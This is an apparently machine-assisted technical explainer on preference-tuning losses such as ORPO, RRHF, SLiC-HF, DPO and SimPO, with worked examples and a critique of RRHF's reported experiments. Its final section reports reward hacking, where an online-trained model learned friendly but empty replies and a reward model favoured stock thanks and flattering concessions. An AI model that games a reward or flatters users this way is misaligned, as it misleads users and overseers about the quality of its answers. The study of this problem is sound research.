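$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w} - \log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\right)$$

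$P_w$ and $P_l$ are the exponentials of the two responses' length-normalised log-probabilities, so each is the geometric mean of its response's token probabilities. Unlike the probability of a whole response, these averages are large enough for $1-P$ to differ noticeably from 1.

The log-odds of the rejected response are $\log P_l - \log(1-P_l)$, so lowering them combines minimising $\log P_l$ with the unlikelihood term. The first contributes 1 to the gradient with respect to $\log P_l$ and the second contributes $P_l/(1-P_l)$, for a total of $1/(1-P_l)$. When $P_l$ is 0.40, the unlikelihood term contributes 40% of the gradient. The factor $1/(1-P)$ is largest when the probability is high, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when the probability is low.

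The logistic function weakens the push once the preferred response is well ahead. Suppose $P_w$ is 0.30, $P_l$ is 0.40 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The penalty pushes the rejected response's log-probability down with a strength of 0.10 and the preferred one's up with a strength of 0.09, while the SFT term pushes the preferred one up with a further strength of 1. ORPO is mainly SFT with a mild penalty, which helps explain why it can work without a reference model.

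On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, ORPO raised the win rate of the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 to 71.8%, compared with 48.4% for SFT and 50.6% for SFT followed by DPO. The DPO baseline may have been weak, since the same recipe made Llama 2 produce answers that Hong and colleagues couldn't evaluate. An ORPO model built on Mistral scored 91.4% and Zephyr, a well-tuned DPO model with the same base, scored 90.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

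### Training only on wrong answers

Penalties can also improve a model with no good examples at all. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, the second with its step-by-step "thinking" mode turned off. One round of training went as follows:

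1. The current model writes eight answers to each of 1,024 problems.
2. A program checks whether each final answer is correct.
3. Training discards the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones.

They compared this with training only on the correct answers, and with PPO and GRPO, which use both. They tested the models on held-out MATH problems and two other sets of contest problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 reflects ordinary accuracy, while Pass@k for a large $k$ shows whether the model can still find a variety of solutions.

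Penalising only wrong answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Pass@1 about as much as the other methods did. At 256 attempts, it generally outperformed them and matched or beat the untrained model. Training only on correct answers also improved Pass@1, but beyond eight attempts it did worse than the untrained model. Raising the probability of the correct solutions the model happens to write takes probability away from every alternative, including other correct solutions.

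These are the results for Qwen3-4B on MATH:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on wrong answers | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GRPO | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| No training, thinking mode on | 94.5% | 97.8% |

Training only on correct answers didn't improve this model. The penalty succeeded, but the last row shows that the model could already solve these problems in its other mode. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalty refines what a model knows instead of teaching it new behaviour. Their evidence comes from only one family of models and only from mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

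#### Why these penalties don't wreck the model

The main difference from the failures above is that the wrong answers come from the current model, so they are mistakes it would otherwise make. Improbable mistakes rarely appear in the samples, so they are rarely penalised. Once the model solves a problem in all eight attempts, that problem no longer affects training. Ordinary DPO, by contrast, reuses the same rejected response on every pass through the data, however improbable it has become.

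The size of the pushes matters too. Zhu and colleagues' loss lowers $p$ itself, not $\log p$. For a wrong token with probability $p$, the pushes on the logits are proportional to

$$\text{wrong token: } -p(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{any other token } j\text{: } +p\,p_j$$

Both pushes are exactly $1-p$ times those of the unlikelihood penalty. They shrink for improbable tokens, as in unlikelihood training, but also for tokens the model is nearly certain of. This protects the harmless words in a bad response. In the earlier example of "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the unlikelihood penalty pushed "of" down by 0.99 and "Sydney" by 0.30. Here the pushes are 0.01 and 0.21, and the share of the total push that falls on "Sydney" rises from about 7% to 30%.

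*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that because each alternative gains in proportion to its current probability, negative feedback strengthens the dominant line of reasoning and suppresses less common but valid ones. The model would then permanently lose its variety. *SPS* also treats squeezing as an obstacle to exploration in reinforcement learning.

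Both accounts can be right at different stages of training. In the four-token example, penalising the most probable token spread probability over all the others, while penalising the rarest concentrated it on the most probable one. Early in training, many of a model's mistakes are also its most probable answers, so penalising them spreads probability over alternatives. Later, when a correct solution has become dominant, the remaining mistakes are rare, and each penalty tends to strengthen that solution at the expense of other correct ones. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model's entropy (a measure of how spread out its predictions are) stayed close to its original level throughout, which is evidence against a collapse in training runs of that length.

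However, sampling from the model isn't enough to make a penalty safe. Razin and colleagues also sampled both responses from the model they were training, though only once, before training began, and its refusals still fell by more than half. The penalised responses were mostly refusals, which were the right kind of response. A model should avoid a wrong answer to a mathematics problem whatever the alternatives are, so penalising one is much less likely to do harm.

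## How does RRHF turn a ranking of responses into a training signal?

RRHF penalises a model whenever it scores a worse response above a better one. The penalty disappears once the order is right, so RRHF doesn't set how far apart the scores should be.

### The algorithm

RRHF processes each prompt in five steps:

1. Collect several responses from any source. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues had the starting model write four and added two from the dataset, one that people had preferred and one that they had rejected.
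2. Rate each response with a reward model or human labels.
3. Compute each response's length-normalised log-probability under the model in training.
4. For every pair in which the worse response has the higher score, add the gap between the two scores to the loss.
5. Add an SFT loss on the response with the best rating.

Steps 1 and 2 normally happen once, before training. The other steps happen at every update. As formulas, they are

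$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log P_\pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log P_\pi(y_{i',t} \mid x, y_{i',<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th response, $|y_i|$ is its number of tokens, $r_i$ is its rating, and $P_\pi$ is the probability under the model in training. The response with the best rating is $y_{i'}$. Despite the letter, $p_i$ is a log-probability, so it is negative. The total loss is $L_{\text{rank}} + L_{\text{ft}}$, with equal weights.

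Suppose a prompt has three responses:

| Response | Rating | Tokens | Total log-probability | Length-normalised log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | 20 | −24 | −1.2 |
| B | Middle | 30 | −27 | −0.9 |
| C | Worst | 10 | −15 | −1.5 |

The model scores B above A, although A ranks higher, so this pair adds −0.9 − (−1.2) = 0.3 to the ranking loss. The model correctly scores both A and B above C, so those pairs add nothing. The ranking loss is therefore 0.3, and the SFT loss on A is 24.

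If the model's scores were in exactly the wrong order, with A at −1.5, B at −1.2 and C at −0.9, all three pairs would add to the ranking loss, which would be 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.2. Training would push A's score up and C's score down, each with a strength of 2. B's score would get no net push, because its pair with A pushes it down as hard as its pair with C pushes it up. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 for three responses to 15 for the six in the main experiments.

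#### How much of this is imitation?

In the example, the SFT loss is 80 times the ranking loss, but the gradients matter more than the size of the losses. The misordered pair pushes up the log-probability of each of A's 20 tokens with a strength of 1/20, while the SFT loss pushes up each one with a strength of 1. The formula as printed therefore makes imitation 20 times as strong as one misordered pair, and this ratio grows with the length of the best response.

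If a program averages the SFT loss over tokens, that loss is 1.2 and its push on each token is 0.05, the same as from the misordered pair. SFT software usually averages this loss, and Yuan and colleagues describe their code as SFT code with 30 lines added, so the two losses may be much more evenly balanced than the formula suggests. In preliminary experiments, they multiplied the ranking loss by 10 and by 100 and got worse results.

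Once the model ranks all the responses correctly, the ranking loss is zero and RRHF becomes plain SFT on the best response. The ranking loss can become positive again, because SFT on good responses can also make similar bad ones more probable, as Hong and colleagues found. If the model then ranks a worse response above a better one, RRHF starts pushing the worse one down again.

### What the ranking loss ignores

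#### The size of the gap between scores

A correctly ordered pair adds nothing to the ranking loss, however small the gap. If A scored −0.899 and B −0.900, the loss would be zero, although the model would barely distinguish them. The loss would also be zero if the model gave every response the same score. The ranking loss therefore penalises the model only when it scores a worse response above a better one. The SFT term pushes the best response's score above the others.

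Many ranking losses avoid this by including a margin, a minimum gap between the scores of the better and worse responses. Yuan and colleagues left the margin out because they got good results without it and tuning it takes time.

When a pair is out of order, the ranking loss pushes equally hard whether the gap is 0.01 or 3. It lowers the worse response's log-probability, as the DPO paper's "unlikelihood" baseline did, but stops once that response scores below the better ones. This should limit the squeezing that comes from penalising improbable responses.

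RRHF doesn't rule out squeezing. A bad human-written response may be very improbable under the model and still score higher than a good one, in which case RRHF pushes it down further. The ranking loss can also reach zero while the better response loses probability. If A, the better response, fell from −1.2 to −1.6 and B fell from −0.9 to −1.7, they would be in the right order, but the model would be less likely to write either. The SFT term counteracts this only for the best response, so the second-best can still become less likely.

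#### The size of the gap between ratings

RRHF uses only the order of the ratings, so it treats ratings of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0 the same as ratings of 5, 2 and 1. Yuan and colleagues chose this approach because they consider comparisons easier to learn than absolute rewards. It also lets developers switch to a reward model with a different scale without retuning anything.

The drawback is that a tiny difference in ratings counts as much as a large one, even though it is more likely to be noise. The reward model in the main experiments agreed with the human choice only 68% of the time on test data. If it ranks two nearly equal responses in the wrong order, RRHF trains the language model towards that order at full strength.

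The sum includes only pairs with $r_i < r_j$, so pairs with equal ratings don't count. This matters when the ratings are coarse. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate five responses from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and added up the four ratings. There are only 17 possible totals, so ties are likely. The formula also doesn't specify which response the model should imitate when two tie for best.

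#### Which words are at fault

RRHF's ranking loss applies to whole responses, as does the token-by-token unlikelihood penalty on rejected responses, but comparing responses helps to locate the fault. Suppose the worse response is "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the better one is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", with six tokens each. If the model scores the worse one higher, RRHF pushes the first five words down in one response and up in the other, so these pushes cancel exactly. At the last position, it pushes the logit of "Sydney" by −1/6 and that of "Canberra" by +1/6. The unlikelihood penalty fell mostly on the harmless words.

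The cancellation works only for the words the two responses share before their first difference. After that, the model predicts each word from a different context, so RRHF also penalises harmless words in the rest of the worse response. DPO likewise cancels the shared opening and penalises harmless words after it.

### What length normalisation corrects

Longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. In the example, the totals rank the responses C, A, B from highest to lowest, and the averages per token rank them in the reverse order. A ranking loss on the totals would apply no penalty to the pair of A and B and would push C down instead.

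Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), whose later method *SimPO* uses the same score as RRHF, explain the problem with training on total log-probability. If the preferred response is longer than the rejected one, the model has to inflate the longer response's probability to score it higher, which raises the risk of degenerate output. When they removed length normalisation from their own loss, their model wrote longer but worse responses.

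They also argue that the average is closer to what matters when a model generates text. DPO scores a response relative to a reference model, which isn't used during generation. A response can therefore score well under DPO because its probability under the reference model is very low, even if its probability under the trained model is also very low. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher length-normalised log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. RRHF trains this order directly. However, ranking two responses correctly doesn't guarantee a good answer, since the model may generate neither of them.

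Length normalisation leaves several problems in place:

- It can't correct ratings that favour long responses. If the reward model rates a wordy answer best, the SFT term teaches the model to be wordy. Raheja and Pochhi trace "length hacking", the tendency of trained models to pad their answers, to this kind of bias combined with too little regularisation.
- Predictable padding raises the average. Take ten tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0 and add ten nearly certain ones at −0.05 each. The total falls from −10 to −10.5, but the average rises to −0.525. A good answer that ends with a stock phrase may therefore already be ahead of a bad one, and so get no help from the ranking loss.
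- A misordered pair pushes each token in proportion to 1 divided by the response's length. The push on each token's log-probability is 0.1 in a 10-token response but only 0.005 in a 200-token one.

Normalisation also creates a small problem, because the upward and downward pushes on a shared opening no longer cancel exactly when the responses have different lengths. If the better response has 10 tokens and the worse one has 6, each token of a shared opening gets a push of 1/10 up and 1/6 down, for a net push of −0.07. RRHF then makes the opening of a good response less probable, unless the SFT term makes up for it. If RRHF used total log-probabilities, as DPO does, the two pushes would be equal.

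### The family of ranking losses

#### BRIO

Yuan and colleagues adapted their ranking loss from *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a method for summarising news articles. The loss addresses a weakness of likelihood training, which teaches a model to give high probability to one human-written summary but not how to rank the others. Liu and colleagues used the summarisation model BART to generate several summaries of each article, then took the best and the worst as measured by word overlap with the human summary. BART gave the better one a higher probability only 55% of the time, barely more often than chance.

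The BRIO loss numbers the summaries from best to worst and compares every pair:

$$L_{\text{ctr}} = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big), \qquad f(S) = \frac{\log p(S \mid D)}{|S|^{\alpha}}$$

$S_i$ is the $i$-th best summary, $D$ is the article, and $\lambda$ sets the margin. The exponent $\alpha$ controls the length correction, where 0 gives the total log-probability and 1 gives the average. RRHF is the special case with $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$.

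BRIO's margin grows with the difference in rank. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the best response has to lead the second-best by 0.2 and the third-best by 0.4. In the example, A leads C by only 0.3, so BRIO adds 0.1 to the loss for a pair that RRHF ignores. *BRIDO* (2025), a successor for reducing invented facts in summaries, also allows a margin proportional to the difference in quality scores, so it can use the size of that difference, which RRHF discards.

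BRIO also adds a likelihood loss, but on the human-written summary instead of the best candidate. It needs this term because the ranking loss constrains only the order of whole summaries, leaving the model largely free in how it spreads probability over individual tokens. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the ranking loss alone, it could still evaluate summaries but was no longer useful for writing them. RRHF needs its SFT term for the same reason.

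The BRIO and RRHF teams came to opposite conclusions about how heavily to weight the ranking loss. BRIO did best with a weight of 100. Its word-overlap score rose from 44.3 without a ranking loss to 46.0 at a weight of 1 and 47.8 at 100, then fell to 46.8 at 1,000. A weight of 100 made RRHF worse. The tasks and models differ, but the explanation could also simply be that the two programs average their losses differently.

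#### SLiC and SLiC-HF

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), also from 2022, likewise ranked a model's outputs by their similarity to a human reference. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity with human preferences, a month after RRHF appeared. Their loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log P_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

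where $\delta$ is the margin, which they set to 1, and $\lambda$ is now the weight of the SFT term. The response to imitate, $y_{\text{ref}}$, can be either a human-written one or the best of the model's own, and the choice made little difference. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that the margin can also vary with the difference in score or rank.

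SLiC-HF uses total log-probabilities, so response length affects the comparison. It also uses fewer pairs than RRHF. In one version, the model generates eight responses and a ranking model compares them in a knockout tournament, which yields seven pairs, while RRHF would use all 28 possible pairs.

In another version, Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human comparisons of summaries from other models, and the trained model's summaries kept getting longer. Using totals may have contributed, but the same loss converged when the summaries came from the model itself. This supports their explanation that the other models' summaries were too different from what their model would write.

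#### DPO and SimPO

DPO and SimPO replace the hinge, the $\max(0, \cdot)$ function, with a logistic loss, which gets smaller as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Both methods therefore keep widening the gap after the pair is in order, though with less and less force. DPO measures the gap relative to the reference model and uses total log-probabilities. SimPO combines RRHF's score with a logistic loss and a margin $\gamma$:

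$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, p_w - \beta\, p_l - \gamma\big)$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the length-normalised log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Meng and colleagues generally got good results with a margin of 0.5 to 1.5 and $\beta$ at 2 to 2.5. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the preferred response has to lead by 0.5 per token before the loss falls below 0.69, its value when the gap exactly equals the margin. They found that a larger margin improved the model's responses up to a point and then made them worse. SimPO has no SFT term.

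These are the losses for each pair in the example, without the SFT terms. For BRIO, $\alpha$ is 1:

| Method | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| BRIO, λ = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| SLiC-HF, δ = 1 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| DPO, at the start of training | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 1.78 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The rows use different scales, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. RRHF and SLiC-HF act on entirely different pairs only because RRHF uses averages and SLiC-HF uses totals. DPO initially gives all three pairs equal weight, including those already in the right order. SimPO also acts on every pair but gives the most weight to the one in the wrong order.

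Raheja and Pochhi unify several of these methods by writing each loss as a function of a gap $z$ between the preferred and rejected responses. DPO is $-\log\sigma(z)$ and SLiC-HF is $\max(0, 1-z)$. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, is $(z-1)^2$, which also penalises gaps larger than 1. RRHF would be $\max(0, -z)$.

This helps compare the shapes of the losses, but it obscures what $z$ measures. Raheja and Pochhi define $z$ relative to a reference model, which neither SLiC-HF nor RRHF uses. They also link RRHF to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to complete rankings by treating a ranking as the result of repeatedly choosing the best remaining response. RRHF does use complete rankings, but it splits them into separate pairs and doesn't model how people choose.

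### Why RRHF needs only one or two models

RRHF compares each response with the others to the same prompt, so it doesn't need PPO's value model. The reward model rates all the responses before training starts, and developers can store the ratings with the responses. If people supply the ratings, RRHF doesn't need a reward model either.

Yuan and colleagues drop the reference model because the responses are fixed in advance, but related methods provide a better argument for doing so. Zhao and colleagues use the SFT term to keep the model close to its starting point without a second copy of the weights, and report that an explicit KL penalty performed about the same in the original SLiC experiments. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO models stayed fairly close to where they started even without a KL penalty, and attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness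 of large models. Both results suggest that a reference model is often unnecessary when training is short and cautious, though neither tested RRHF.

RRHF needs a second model, the reward model, when developers want fresh responses during training. The model in training then writes new responses at regular intervals, and the reward model rates them. In this setting, the model in training learned to exploit the reward model, so Yuan and colleagues added a KL penalty to restrain it. The penalty requires a reference model, which brings the total to three, only one fewer than PPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats the purpose of the method.

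With human ratings, RRHF's ranking loss serves the same purpose as the reward-model loss in InstructGPT, since both raise the score of the preferred response relative to the other. RRHF uses a hinge loss instead of a logistic one, and its score is the log-probability that the model already computes, not the output of an extra layer. One network therefore learns both to write responses and to rate them. With a single response per prompt, there are no pairs to compare, and RRHF is identical to SFT.

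RRHF uses fewer models than PPO but needs more memory per prompt, because it processes all the responses to a prompt together. Yuan and colleagues could fit only one prompt at a time on each 80-gigabyte graphics processor, even after cutting prompts and responses to 192 tokens. With eight processors and a 7-billion-parameter model, generating the responses beforehand took four to six hours, and training took another four to six. Training took about 30 hours when the responses were generated during training instead.

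## Does RRHF match reinforcement learning in its authors' experiments?

RRHF matches PPO in its developers' tests, both in scores from the reward model used in training and in human judgments. But the developers barely tuned PPO, and RRHF also trained on responses that were not used in PPO training. When RRHF used only the model's own responses, PPO scored slightly higher.

### The comparison on reward

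Yuan and colleagues started with three 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions; Alpaca, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions; and Alpaca-sft, which they made by fine-tuning Alpaca on preferred responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

RRHF trained on six responses to each prompt. Two were the preferred and rejected responses from the dataset, and the starting model generated the other four using either ordinary beam search or diverse beam search, which penalises partial responses for resembling each other.

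The same public reward model, Dahoas's undocumented *gptj-rm-static*, rated the responses for training and scored the finished models on test prompts. Its scores have no absolute meaning, so only the differences between them matter. As a rough guide to scale, the human-preferred responses score 0.24 higher on average than the rejected ones.

| Responses | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Rejected responses in the dataset | −1.48 |
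| Preferred responses in the dataset | −1.24 |
| Alpaca before training | −1.18 |
| Alpaca with PPO | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, beam search | −1.03 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.02 |
| Best of four responses from untrained Alpaca | −0.97 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, second iteration | −0.96 |
| Alpaca with RRHF, third iteration | −0.94 |

In each later round, the model from the previous round writes the four responses and training starts again. RRHF and PPO are level after one round, but RRHF scores 0.07 to 0.09 higher after two or three, which is about a third of the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Perplexity, measured with GPT-2, stayed close to 14 throughout.

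RRHF's lead looks larger from the other two starting models, but the dataset responses explain much of it:

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF, beam search | RRHF, dataset responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.27 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca-sft | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.14 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 | −1.31 |

PPO learns only from the model's own responses, and LLaMA's are poor. RRHF can also learn from the dataset, and training on its two responses per prompt was enough to bring LLaMA's reward score to −1.31. Adding LLaMA's own responses improved the score by only 0.04, and made it slightly worse when they were generated with diverse beam search. Training on the same two dataset responses lowered Alpaca's score from −1.18 to −1.31, because the reward model already rated Alpaca's own responses higher than those in the dataset.

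The fairest comparison with PPO is the run in which Alpaca learned only from its own four responses. It scored −1.08, compared with −1.03 for PPO. So RRHF's ability to use responses from any source is an advantage, but this result does not suggest that training with its loss improves a model more than PPO does when both use the same responses.

#### How good was the PPO baseline?

Yuan and colleagues took most of their PPO settings from trlX, an open-source reinforcement learning library, which had used them for a different model with 6 billion parameters. This matters because PPO is sensitive to its settings. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, found that good results depended on large batches, a suitable learning rate and rescaled rewards. The model overfitted to the reward model when the drift penalty was too weak or the run was too long.

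Havrilla and colleagues also froze most of the network and trained only eight layers. The RRHF paper suggests that its PPO runs likewise updated only part of the model, whereas RRHF apparently updated all of it. This is another difference between the two methods besides the loss, though it may not have hurt PPO much. On a simple sentiment task, Havrilla and colleagues could freeze about half the layers before the highest achievable reward fell.

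Havrilla and colleagues found that people preferred responses from their PPO models to those from SFT models of the same size at least 60% of the time on the helpful part of Anthropic's data. They got similar results with a fraction of the compute using an offline method, which learns from a fixed dataset. For this method, labelling responses +1 or −1 directly from human preferences worked better than using the reward model's scores. They think the reward model sometimes ranks a pair in the wrong order. RRHF's main experiments have the same weakness, since they use the reward model to rank even the two responses people had already compared.

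### What a higher reward can show

A higher test reward shows that a method is good at optimising this reward model, but people may not prefer its responses, because the method may have learned the reward model's mistakes along with its good judgements. This is hard to rule out in these experiments because Alpaca scored above the human-preferred responses before any further training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this problem using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preference labels, then optimised against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then fell as they kept optimising for a higher proxy reward.

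The amount of preference data limits how far this can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified setting, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards across responses, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. With $M$ at 100,000 and $p$ at 0.001, the logarithm is 5.3, so a divergence of more than 5.3 can't raise the limit any further. The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, which real responses surely aren't. But the formula's predicted dependence on $K$ and $M$ also fitted experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters.

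Picking the best of six responses is mild optimisation by this standard, with a divergence of at most log 6 − 5/6, or about 0.96. If one round of RRHF moves the model about that far, exploiting the reward model is unlikely to do much damage. But training can move the model further than selection alone would, and each iteration adds to the distance.

### What human judges preferred

Yuan and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge 100 pairs of responses for each comparison. The counts against PPO differ slightly between an earlier version of the paper and the final one, from NeurIPS 2023. The other two rows come from the earlier version. RRHF here means one round with diverse beam search.

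| RRHF compared with | RRHF wins | Ties | RRHF loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses in the dataset | 60 | 32 | 8 |
| PPO, earlier version | 28 | 52 | 20 |
| PPO, final version | 27 | 48 | 25 |
| RRHF, second iteration | 0 | 92 | 8 |

RRHF's 27 wins and 25 losses against PPO are effectively a tie, although Yuan and colleagues write that RRHF outperforms PPO. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about nine times in ten, and one at least as large as the earlier 28 to 20 would appear about three times in ten. With so few decided pairs, the test could still miss a noticeable advantage for either method.

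The judges also often disagreed with each other. On 30 pairs that all of them labelled, two judges gave the same answer 57.7% of the time and preferred opposite responses 15.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, one called a tie and the other didn't.

The comparison with the dataset is much clearer. As with the reward model's scores, the trained Alpaca's responses came out ahead of the ones people had preferred. But this is weak evidence for RRHF, since Alpaca already scored above those responses before RRHF training. The dataset's responses came from older models, and many are curt. In one example, a user asks about whitening clothes with Clorox, a brand of bleach. The dataset's response says only that Clorox is more toxic and harmful than vinegar, while RRHF's says the user can use it and also suggests baking soda.

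Judges preferred the second iteration's response to the first's in eight of 100 pairs and saw no difference in the other 92. With no losses, the eight wins are unlikely to be chance. The 0.06 improvement in mean reward therefore corresponds to a better response in perhaps one case in twelve.

### Does RRHF learn best-of-n?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that RRHF teaches a model to write, at the first attempt, a response as good as the best of the $n$ it trained on. If so, developers would pay for the sampling once, during training, instead of every time someone uses the model. The evidence is that the trained model's mean reward comes close to the average reward of the best response to each training prompt:

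| Training responses for Alpaca | Average of all | Average of the best per prompt | Trained model on test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Model only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Both, first iteration | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Both, second iteration | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Both, third iteration | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

The claim holds up well in the first three rows, where the trained model is within 0.07 of the best responses in each row and far above the average response. The model falls behind in the later iterations. From the first to the third, the best training responses improved by 0.30, but the trained model improved by only 0.08.

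The comparison isn't quite like for like, because Yuan and colleagues cut off test responses after the first turn before scoring them, but not training responses. The prompts differ too, and a model may do better on prompts it has trained on than on new ones. There are signs of this in the averages. In the first iteration, Alpaca's own responses to training prompts averaged −1.21, close to its −1.18 on test prompts. By the third, excluding the two dataset responses, the model's own responses averaged about −0.83, but the model that wrote them scored only −0.96 on test prompts. So some of the growing gap probably comes from the model learning the training prompts rather than from a failure to imitate the best responses.

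#### An equation that doesn't match the claim

The formula that Yuan and colleagues give for this idea describes something else:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(x)}\,R(x,y) \;=\; \max_i\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y_i\sim\rho_i(x)}\,R(x,y_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $R$ is the reward, and $\rho_i$ is the $i$-th source of responses. The right-hand side averages each source's reward over all prompts and then picks the best source. Best-of-n instead picks the best response to each prompt and then averages the rewards.

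Suppose source A's responses score 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, while source B's score 2 and 0. A averages 2 and B averages 1, so the formula gives 2. The best responses to the two prompts score 2 and 3, so best-of-n gives 2.5. The formula also conflicts with the sentence that follows it, in which Yuan and colleagues expect the trained model to beat every source, because under the formula the model would only equal the best one. The results support their description rather than their equation, since the model that learned only from Alpaca's responses scored −1.08, above those responses' average of −1.21.

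#### Matching the average isn't matching best-of-n

Even a perfect match in mean reward wouldn't prove that a model has learned best-of-n, because two models with the same mean reward can write very different responses. One might give varied answers while the other always uses the same safe formula. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) set the stricter goal of bringing the model's whole distribution of responses close to that of best-of-n. They also train repeatedly, from a starting point that moves as the model improves.

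*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that one round of training a model to imitate best-of-n can make it only as good as best-of-n from the original model. Further improvement requires more rounds. RRHF's results roughly follow this pattern. Picking the best of four responses from Alpaca before RRHF training scores −0.97. One round of RRHF scores slightly lower, and a second round scores about the same. The match is loose because RRHF also trained on the two dataset responses.

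### What the ranking loss contributes

Without the ranking loss, RRHF is just supervised fine-tuning on the best-rated response. Yuan and colleagues tried this with Alpaca and ordinary beam search. Alpaca's mean reward rose from −1.18 to −1.14 without the ranking loss and to −1.03 with it, so the ranking loss accounts for nearly three-quarters of the improvement.

The RRHF ablation covers only one starting model and one sampling method, but a later paper makes its result more believable. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports that SFT on best-of-n responses is valid in theory but uses data inefficiently, and that it improved the starting model only marginally. Imitating only the best response ignores the information in the others.

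In the runs on dataset responses, Alpaca-sft learned only to imitate the preferred responses and scored −1.46. RRHF also used the rejected responses and scored −1.31. The two runs used different releases of the data and different training settings, so the ranking loss may not explain the whole difference.

#### The trained model as a judge

Since an RRHF model can also rate responses, Yuan and colleagues tested how often several models gave the human-preferred response the higher score:

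| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The reward model used in training | 68.49% |
| Alpaca with RRHF | 61.75% |
| Alpaca with PPO | 46.03% |
| Alpaca | 45.13% |
| LLaMA | 45.09% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the untrained models slightly favoured the responses that people rejected. PPO hardly changed this tendency, even though it improved Alpaca's own responses as much as RRHF did. A model can apparently learn to write better responses without learning to assign higher probability to good responses it didn't write.

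RRHF did learn this, which is unsurprising because its loss trains that ordering directly. It still scores nearly 7 points below the reward model. Doing better would have been hard, since RRHF learned from that model's ratings, including its errors. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training on human rankings might work better, but they didn't test this in these experiments.

### When the model exploited the reward

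RRHF achieved its highest reward in the online version, which used fresh responses during training. Mean reward rose to 0.34, which is 1.58 above the human-preferred responses. That margin is more than six times the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. But the replies had become friendly and empty, because the model had found a style that the reward model scored highly whatever the question.

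Reward models trained on this data seem prone to such mistakes. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines another reward model of about the same size, also trained on Anthropic's comparisons. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably, as did having the assistant say that it was wrong and the user was right. With fixed responses, RRHF can reward such phrases only where they already occur. In the online version, the language model can produce more of them, score higher and learn to produce still more.

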